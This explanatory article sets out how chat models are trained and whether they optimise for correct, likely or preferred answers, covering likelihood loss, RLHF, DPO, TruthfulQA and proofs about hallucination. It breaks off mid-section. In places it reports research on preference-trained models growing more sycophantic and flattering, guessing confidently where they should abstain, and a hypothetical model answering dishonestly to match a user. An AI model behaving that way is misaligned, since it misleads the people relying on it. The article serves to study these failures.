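# Do language models optimise for correct answers, likely text or preferred answers?

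## How a chat model is trained and what each stage rewards

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, appending it and repeating. Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer requests. Many people now use them as sources of information, so it matters what kind of answer the training produces. An answer may be correct, what people usually write, or what people like to read. Usually it is all three, so it is hard to tell from ordinary answers which of these the models optimise for.

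Developers train a chat model in stages, each with a different measure of success. The first stage produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, describes a base model as continuing the user's text instead of answering it. Given the line "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may well produce a second quiz question.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The probability that a model gives to a piece of text is the text's likelihood. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of that probability, the cross-entropy loss:

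$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 nats if it gave it 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave it 0.01.

Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in a corpus, and that the next word is Canberra, the right answer, 60% of the time and Sydney 40% of the time. (The shares are invented.) A model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 pays on average

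$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.67 \text{ nats.}$$

A model that puts 0.99 on Canberra and 0.01 on Sydney pays

$$-0.6\ln 0.99 - 0.4\ln 0.01 \approx 1.85 \text{ nats.}$$

The second model is closer to the truth but scores much worse, because every "Sydney" in the corpus adds 4.6 nats to its loss. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so no prediction scores better than 0.6 and 0.4.

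The finished model's output also depends on how the operator picks tokens from the predicted probabilities. If the model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40%, always taking the most probable token produces Canberra every time, while sampling in proportion to the probabilities produces Sydney in four answers out of ten. The probabilities themselves depend on the preceding text. Suppose half of the sentences naming Australia's capital come from encyclopedias, which always say Canberra, and half from forum posts, which say Canberra only 20% of the time. The overall split is still 60 to 40, but a model that can tell the two sources apart has an average loss of about 0.25 nats instead of 0.67. The loss therefore rewards a model both for learning what encyclopedias contain and for predicting "Sydney" in forum posts.

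A developer who wants an assistant needs to train the model further after pretraining. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception held by half of all people without asserting it in half of its answers about it.

### Instruction tuning

All training after pretraining is called post-training. It normally begins with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on pairs of a request and a good answer. The loss is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, now computed on the example answers, so the model learns to imitate the target response, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it.

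The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs, and that this stage had about 13,000 training prompts. If a contractor answers the question about Australia with "Canberra", the loss raises the probability of "Canberra" after similar questions. It would do the same for "Sydney" if the contractor had written that, so this stage rewards correct answers only when the contractors' answers are correct.

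When InstructGPT was trained on example answers, its loss on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass, and it began to overfit. Ouyang and colleagues still made 16 passes because further training raised the ratings people gave to its outputs. Even at this early stage, they put human preference ahead of the likelihood of held-out answers.

### Preference learning

Judging which of two answers is better takes less work than writing a good one. In preference learning, the developer collects such judgements and trains on them. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. The link between the numbers and the judgements is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

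$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. It depends only on the gap between the two rewards, which equals the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers $y_1$. If 70% of judges prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", the best-fitting reward model scores Canberra higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The fitting gives equal weight to a judge who has looked the answer up and a judge who goes by the tone. The fit is also loose. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements they had trained on, which is about as often as two contractors agreed with each other.

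The developer then lets the chat model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its usual objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

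Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the instruction-tuned model from which it started. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on. The optimal model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

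Suppose the starting model gives Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4, and the reward gap is 0.85, as above. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum gives Canberra 78%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives Canberra more than 99.9%, so a mild majority among the judges becomes near-certainty in the model. The same arithmetic would raise the probability of Sydney if the judges preferred a polished sentence about Sydney to a bare "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses that case as an illustration.

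The penalty therefore pulls the model back towards text that was already likely. For the main InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues also added a term for the log-likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, because preference training alone had lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The full objective thus combined approval, closeness to the demonstrations and likelihood of web text. It had no separate term for truth, which could influence the objective only through the contractors' judgement. Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors to consider truthfulness, but when labelling for training, to put helpfulness to the user first if the two conflicted. For the final evaluation, they told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

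Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced a year later, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best solution for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt only. Two answers to the same prompt share that constant, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry gap. What remains is a loss on the chat model itself, for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

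$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO takes less computation than RLHF and is simpler to run, but it still trains the model towards the answers that judges prefer.

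### Answers that a program can check

A program can check the answers to some requests, for example by comparing the result of a sum with an answer key or running code against tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts such tasks and the result of the check determines the reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, samples several answers to the same question and scores each one relative to the rest of its group, as *WildTrace* explains. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. If a right answer gets 1 point and a wrong one gets 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each answer's score is its points minus this average, so right answers score +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right,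 or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Of the stages so far, only this one bases its reward directly on agreement with a known answer. Whether the habit of answering correctly carries over to questions that no program checks is a separate issue. Most of the checkable tasks are in mathematics and programming. A question about an obscure historical figure can also have an answer key, but someone has to compile it.

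### How current pipelines differ

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning as the standard pipeline. It adds that developers of commercial systems rarely run the sequence just once from start to finish, and instead keep revising the preference data and reward models. Recent open models also differ considerably from InstructGPT in what each stage contains.

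The fullest record comes from Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI has released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, whose training relies very little on human judges. The model is first pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It then goes through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens that includes instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model has seen more than ordinary text. The roughly 2.3 million instruction-tuning examples contain answers generated by other language models. For much of the code and for requests with exact formal constraints, the developers kept only answers that passed an automatic check, which adds a test of correctness to a stage that otherwise rewards imitation.

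Ettinger and colleagues made the 200,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think without asking people which answers they preferred. For each prompt, they labelled an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as preferred and one from a related 0.6-billion-parameter model as rejected, assuming that the larger model reasons better. The last stage is reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general chat, with rewards based on a mixture of automatic checks and scores from another model. They dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model because they found that training stayed stable without it.

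DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further in using models to judge models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company checked easily verified answers with rules and test cases. For other tasks, it replaced the usual reward model with the chat model itself, which was trained both to answer and to grade answers against a written rubric. It trained more than ten specialist models this way, for mathematics, programming and other fields, then merged them into a single student model. The student writes text, and its loss measures how far its next-token probabilities differ from those of the relevant specialist, so this final stage rewards similarity to models that had learned from checks and grades.

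Other developers use written criteria too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds them in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, and notes that the documentation is often incomplete. The criteria for GLM-5's chat and role-playing data include instruction following, coherence, expressiveness and creativity. Learned reward models are also still used. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses one in training for open-ended requests, where no checker exists, and penalises overlong answers.

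The companies with the most widely used systems disclose less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) says that the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection", and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning as part of the corpus. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but that section doesn't specify what earns the reward. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the training data include synthetic material from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Astra therefore learned to predict some text generated by earlier chat models, and the rewards used to train those models had already shaped that text.

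### Correct, honest, calibrated, helpful

A statement is factually correct if it matches the facts. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is correct no matter who says it, how confidently they say it, or whether the reader likes it. A hallucination is a plausible, confidently worded falsehood in a model's output.

Honesty means saying what one holds true. Suppose a model's internal states mark Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it answers "Sydney" because the user has just said so. That answer is dishonest. A model that had only ever seen "Sydney" in its training text could give the same wrong answer honestly. Honesty is much harder to test than truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that measuring it would require comparing the output with the model's "belief", which they could not read, so they measured whether statements were true instead.

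Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The confidence may be a figure that the model states or a probability that it computes. If a model is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers and seventy are right, it is well calibrated on that set. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. For a toy set of 20 answers:

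| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The expected calibration error is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.17. If the model gave the same 20 answers, 12 of them right, with 60% confidence each time, the error would fall to zero even though the answers had not changed. The base model in the Australian example is calibrated in a different sense, because its 0.6 matches the share of texts that continue with "Canberra", not the probability that Canberra is the capital.

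Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the purpose of the person who asked. A model could say, honestly and with justified confidence, that the capital of Australia is the city where its federal parliament sits. That answer is correct, but it doesn't help someone booking a flight.

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, by saying something like "I don't know". This avoids a falsehood but is less helpful. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the preference-trained versions tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 more often confidently stated something false.

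### Two senses of "optimise"

The word "optimise" can refer to the quantity that a training procedure improves, which differs by stage and is given by the formulas above. It can also refer to what the trained model's behaviour tracks, which is the property that changes the model's answer when it varies from one question to the next. The formulas don't settle this second sense, because many different behaviours can earn the same score on a finite set of training examples. For example, a model that gives the true answer and a model that gives the most common answer will look the same on questions about the capitals of France, Japan and Egypt. They can be told apart only by a question whose true answer is not the most common one, such as the Australian question when "Sydney" has become the more common answer in the corpus.

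Experiments show that training a model on people's preferences can make it more or less accurate. InstructGPT, which was trained on contractors' preferences, invented information in 21% of cases on tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Chaduvula and colleagues applied standard DPO to seven open models and measured how often each produced noticeable factual errors. The rate fell in two models and rose in five. For example, it fell from 42% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and rose from 18% to 24% in Qwen2-7B. The exact count is uncertain, because another language model did the grading and one of the five increases, in Qwen2.5-14B, was under one percentage point. But the larger changes still went in opposite directions under the same loss. Preference training can also increase sycophantic agreement, in which a model fits its answer to the user's view at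 the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of such agreement more than doubled in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after the DPO stage.

Researchers hold four main views about what chat models optimise for. The first is that they still reproduce likely text, so they will repeat a falsehood that is common enough in the training data. The second is that predicting text well requires some knowledge of the facts behind it, so pretraining already teaches a model a good deal about what is true. The third, held by critics of preference learning, is that this training steers models towards whatever judges approve of, including flattery and unearned confidence. The fourth is that models guess because developers select for high scores on tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

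## The view that models reproduce likely text

The case for this view starts from the pretraining loss, which rewards a model as much for predicting a common falsehood as for predicting an equally common truth. On most subjects people write more true sentences than false ones, so a model that matches their text will usually produce true sentences too, but only as a by-product of producing likely text.

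In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use an invented post, "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday", to illustrate how a model can predict text very well and still be an unreliable source of facts. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if a model uses the same probabilities to make up whole posts of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because far more such lunches are possible than actually happened.

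Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view its best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They argued that the text seems meaningful because readers supply the meaning.

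In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that programs like ChatGPT cannot care about truth and that their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. They call this output "bullshit", a term they take from Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit". In a passage quoted in a Language Log post also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter may get the facts right but misleads people about what he is up to. The label covers correct answers as well as wrong ones, since the same process produces both. The philosophers prefer it to "hallucination", and they think the choice of word matters because such descriptions shape what the public and policymakers expect of the technology.

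Frankfurt's definition is hard to apply to a program, because a program would need an aim of its own before it could hide one. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about one's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They rest their case mainly on the soft kind. Their one substantive claim is then that nothing in the model is sensitive to truth, which they infer largely from what its designers made it to do.

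### Common falsehoods and TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) draws a testable prediction from the view. It gives two reasons why a model might produce a false statement. The model may have learned its training text badly, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. Or it may have learned the text well, and the text may contain the falsehood. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has high likelihood on the training distribution, and gives as an example GPT-3's answer that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis. Since larger models fit their training text more closely, Lin and colleagues expected multiplication mistakes to become rarer with size and imitative falsehoods to become more common.

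To test this, they wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and conspiracy theories. They started with questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters. They discarded those it consistently got right and kept 437. They used that experience to write another 380 without trying them on the model first. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

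For the human baseline, one person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, with a suggested limit of two minutes per question. The best model was the largest GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers.

| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| Best model | 58% | 21% | 42% |

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest answered "You smash a mirror", a middle-sized one answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

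In that example, the smallest model's answer counted as true because it contained almost no information, so part of the downward trend could reflect larger models saying more. A multiple-choice version of the test helps to rule this out. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to fixed true and false answers, so a model could not gain by being vague. Larger models still did worse, and none of the models did significantly better than guessing.

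The selection of questions is another possible cause of the decline. Lin and colleagues discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 got right, which put it at a disadvantage against smaller GPT-3 models. But the decline also appeared in other model families, which they had not used for filtering. They also tried trivia questions with the same sentence structure but no popular misconception behind them, and larger models did better on those, so odd wording alone doesn't explain the decline. Imitation remains the best explanation for much of it, although Lin and colleagues accepted that some questions probably exploited other weaknesses.

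The tendency of larger models to produce more imitative falsehoods did not last. Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model of late 2021, did much better on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA than smaller Gopher models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that training on human feedback then improved its score substantially.

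A high score on the benchmark today is weak evidence that a model has stopped imitating common errors. In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner showed that a simple decision tree could answer about 80% of the original multiple-choice questions correctly from patterns in how the options were written, without seeing the questions. Lin's group released a new version with two options per question and recommended it over the old ones, although they found that most models scored about the same on it. The questions have also been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on them.

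### How a generator doubles as a classifier

TruthfulQA concerns falsehoods that many people have written, but there is also a mathematical argument that a model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala proved the first version, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer questions and can abstain. Their work appeared first as a preprint, then in *Nature* in 2026.

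One of their examples is Adam Kalai's own birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open chat model, for the date in day-month form and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The proof turns the problem of generating a correct answer into the simpler problem of recognising one. For example, a question about one person's birthday has 365 plausible answers, one valid and 364 wrong, leaving aside "I don't know" for now. The recognition problem is to label each date in a test as valid or invalid. Half of the test items are valid answers, in the proportions in which they occur in the training text, and the other half are wrong dates picked uniformly at random.

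Any language model can sit this exam without further training. The examiner looks up the probability that the model gives to the date. If the probability is above 1/364, or one divided by the number of possible errors, the examiner records "valid", and otherwise "invalid". Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's error rate when it generates answers and its error rate on this exam obey

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{exam}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

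Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous answers, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates answers above the threshold and how often those answers appear in the training text. When there are many questions, the fraction uses the largest $|V|$ and the smallest $|E|$ for any question.

The factor of two follows from the two ways of failing an exam item:

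- **The model accepts a wrong date.** Any particular wrong date makes up 1/728 of the exam, because the wrong dates share half of it. But if the model accepts the date, it gives it a probability above 1/364, so it will generate that date more than 1/364 of the time. The date therefore adds more than twice as much to the generation errors as to the exam errors.
- **The model rejects a valid date.** Suppose that a share $q$ of the answers in the training text fall below the threshold. Valid answers fill only half of the exam, so rejecting these costs $q/2$. A calibrated model generates below-threshold answers about as often as the text contains them, which is again a share $q$, give or take $\delta$. Valid answers can make up very little of that output, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Nearly all the rest must be errors, so the model's output contains errors at a rate of about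 $q$, or twice $q/2$.

The inequality gives a minimum error rate, and the true rate can be close to that minimum or far above it. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date and gets half of the exam wrong. The inequality then implies an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. Another model has narrowed the birthday down to ten dates, including the right one, and gives each a probability of 10%. It accepts all ten, and its nine mistakes make up only 9/728, or 1.2%, of the exam. The inequality implies an error rate of at least about 2%, but the model will produce a wrong date 90% of the time.

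The argument depends on the miscalibration $\delta$ being small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining. If a model produces above-threshold answers too often compared with the training text, scaling all their probabilities down by a common factor and adjusting the rest to keep the total at 1 would lower its cross-entropy loss. $\delta$ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so if $\delta$ is not zero, an easy improvement is still available. A model flexible enough to make the adjustment should therefore end up with a small $\delta$. OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 offer indirect support. The base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, and reinforcement learning made the calibration worse. The support is only indirect because calibration over four options is easier to measure than calibration over everything a model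 might write.

The inequality covers every cause of poor performance on the exam, including a model too simple for its task. Kalai and colleagues use the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" have "her mind" and "his mind" as possible endings. A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her mind" the same probability $q$ after each. If the two prompts are equally common, its error rate is $\tfrac12(1-q)+\tfrac12 q=\tfrac12$, whatever $q$ is and however much text the model is trained on.

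Newer models can fail in a similar way. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and found the single D. Word frequency is therefore only one of several causes of error, and a better model can remove some of the others.

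### Facts that appear only once

No model can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Kalai and colleagues call a fact like this arbitrary. They formalise the example by treating each person's birthday as a random date, independent of everyone else's, and assuming that the training text contains either the correct date or "I don't know".

For a person whose birthday never appears in the training text, even the best possible model gets half of the exam wrong on average. The text contains no information about the date, so we can treat it as drawn at random after training. Suppose the model accepts a share $a$ of all dates for this person. It then wrongly rejects the true date with probability $1-a$ and wrongly accepts a random false date with probability $a$. True and false dates are equally common in the exam, so the expected error is $\tfrac12(1-a)+\tfrac12 a=\tfrac12$.

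Doubling that half gives 1. The generation error rate is therefore at least roughly the share of birthday statements in new text that are about people whose birthdays did not appear in the training data. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953, which goes back to Alan Turing. If one statement is removed from the training text, its fact would be new to a model trained on the rest only if no other statement repeats it. Averaged over all the statements, the chance of meeting a new fact is therefore about equal to the share of statements whose fact occurs exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate.

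The singleton rate is a proportion of statements, not of people. Suppose a small corpus contains ten birthday statements: five about Einstein, three about a film star and one about each of two private citizens. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

For arbitrary facts the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta$$

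Here sr is the singleton rate and $N$ is the number of training examples. The 2 in the second term counts the two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues use a singleton rate of 20% as their illustration. With 100 million birthday statements (an invented number) and perfect calibration, the bound becomes

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{145.5}{10{,}000} \approx 0.18$$

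The base model would give wrong dates at least 18% of the time if questions came up as often as they do in the training text. With a million statements, this lower bound falls to about 8%, because the correction for chance is larger. Kalai and colleagues also proved that the bound cannot be raised much. A calibrated model could memorise every birthday in the training text and guess evenly for everyone else, and its error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%.

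That model correctly reproduces the birthdays of singletons, the people who appear once. All of its errors concern people who don't appear at all, and the number of singletons only indicates how many such people there are. A real model may also fail to retain a fact that appeared once, which would add errors on top of the bound.

A calibrated model can't avoid these errors by abstaining, because it has to produce "I don't know" as often as the training text does. People rarely publish a sentence saying that they don't know someone's birthday. After the words "was born on", the most likely continuation is a date, and a model that fits the text will produce one. The strongest support for the view that models reproduce likely text is that a model can produce falsehoods because it has learned the form of such sentences well, even when every sentence it was trained on is true.

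### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes error-free training data, a calibrated model and arbitrary facts. The assumption about data barely weakens the conclusion, because Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to raise the error rate further. But because of that assumption, the theorem doesn't describe the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original framework has no separate notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. For a model trained on samples from Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia is true by definition and anything else is a hallucination. If the source were a forum where people sometimes write that Sydney is Australia's capital, "Sydney" would count as a fact.

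The restriction to arbitrary facts matters more. In the original proof, all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, so the model cannot infer which ones are. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get facts that follow rules like these wrong. They suggest that a model might also hallucinate less about lunches if many people ate the same meal in the same place every day, because it could learn their habits.

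Kalai and Vempala make another exception for facts that tend to appear more than once, such as the titles of published articles, which are usually listed in several indexes, reference lists and personal web pages. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, but the theorem does not show that they are unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The theorem therefore applies most strongly to obscure details, such as what one person ate on one day, and does not explain many familiar errors.

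Calibration is the assumption developers can most easily give up. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the effect of doing so on small models trained on artificial biographies. In one experiment, they trained T5-Small normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about the repeated biographies and cut its rate of false statements by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. When they continued normal training instead, accuracy kept improving slowly, but the rate of false statements remained higher.

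The results depended on the type of model. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chat models, late repetition increased hallucination, and repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. These experiments support a trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but they don't provide a reliable method for reducing hallucination. The published paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, matching the initials and affiliations of the two people who proved the original theorem.

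Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava studied a simpler property called innovation, the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. In their framework, a model that never innovates can't hallucinate, because it only repeats true statements. If it does innovate, it will hallucinate with high probability whether or not it is calibrated, because true statements are rare among possible statements and the model can't distinguish them from false ones. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Developers therefore have to stop the model from making up arbitrary details, for example by getting it to abstain.

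Kalai and colleagues draw the same practical conclusion and reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text and would fail the calibration condition. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, also states that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain. The theorem therefore applies to base models that fit their text closely. Post-training can change how often a model abstains, so what it rewards must be part of the reason chat models still invent birthdays, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

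The pretraining loss also doesn't determine what a model represents internally. Two models might both spread their guesses for an unknown person's birthday evenly over 365 dates, though only one has an internal signal that marks the name as unfamiliar. Their losses on birthday sentences would be identical, but a developer could much more easily train the one that has this signal to abstain.

Kalai and Vempala accept this point. They cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal states, token probabilities or answers to follow-up questions, and they see no conflict with their theorem. They argue that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text. This weakens Hicks, Humphries and Slater's inference from a model's design to its indifference to truth, because a false answer could come from a system with no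 information about truth or from one that has the information but produces the likely words anyway.

TruthfulQA doesn't settle whether models only reproduce likely text. Changing GPT-3's prompt changed how often its answers were true, but the share that were both true and informative hardly moved. The prompt therefore mostly affected how often the model gave a definite answer, which is weak evidence that it had true answers it wasn't giving. A model that answers "seven years of bad luck" when asked what happens if you break a mirror may be repeating a frequent phrase, or it may represent the phrase as a superstition that people repeat, and the pretraining loss would be the same in both cases.

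## The view that predicting text teaches models what is true

Sentences in pretraining text are not labelled as true or false, but a model that can tell the difference may still predict the text better. The second view rests on this possibility. Its supporters accept that the loss rewards only prediction, but they argue that a model predicts text much better if it represents the facts the text describes and the people who wrote it.

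The argument about facts is that true statements are consistent with one another. A model that represents Canberra as Australia's capital can use this to predict where an ambassador lives, where a new prime minister takes office and where a march on parliament ends. Representing Sydney as the capital helps mainly to predict sentences that repeat the mistake. Errors are also harder to predict because they vary. For example, a sum has one correct answer, but pupils who get it wrong may write many different numbers.

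Andreas (2022) makes the argument about writers in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A model is trained only on documents, which give no direct evidence of what their writers believed or wanted. But when predicting the next word, it can infer properties of a writer likely to have produced the text so far, and those properties can influence what it writes. This inference lowers the loss, as distinguishing encyclopedias from forum posts did in the earlier example of Australia's capital.

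### How much a model gains by tracking truth

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) calculated how much checking a statement's truth improves prediction in a simple case. Each training example contains two statements, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$, both are true. Otherwise, a random attribute replaces the correct one in both statements. A model that has memorised the facts can check whether the first statement is true and use the result to predict the second.

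If the first statement is true, such a model predicts the second with certainty and pays nothing. If it is false, the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible attributes. A model that doesn't check the first statement pays an extra $-\ln\rho$ on every true pair and, when there are many possible attributes, an extra $-\ln(1-\rho)$ on every false pair. Checking therefore saves on average

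$$H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

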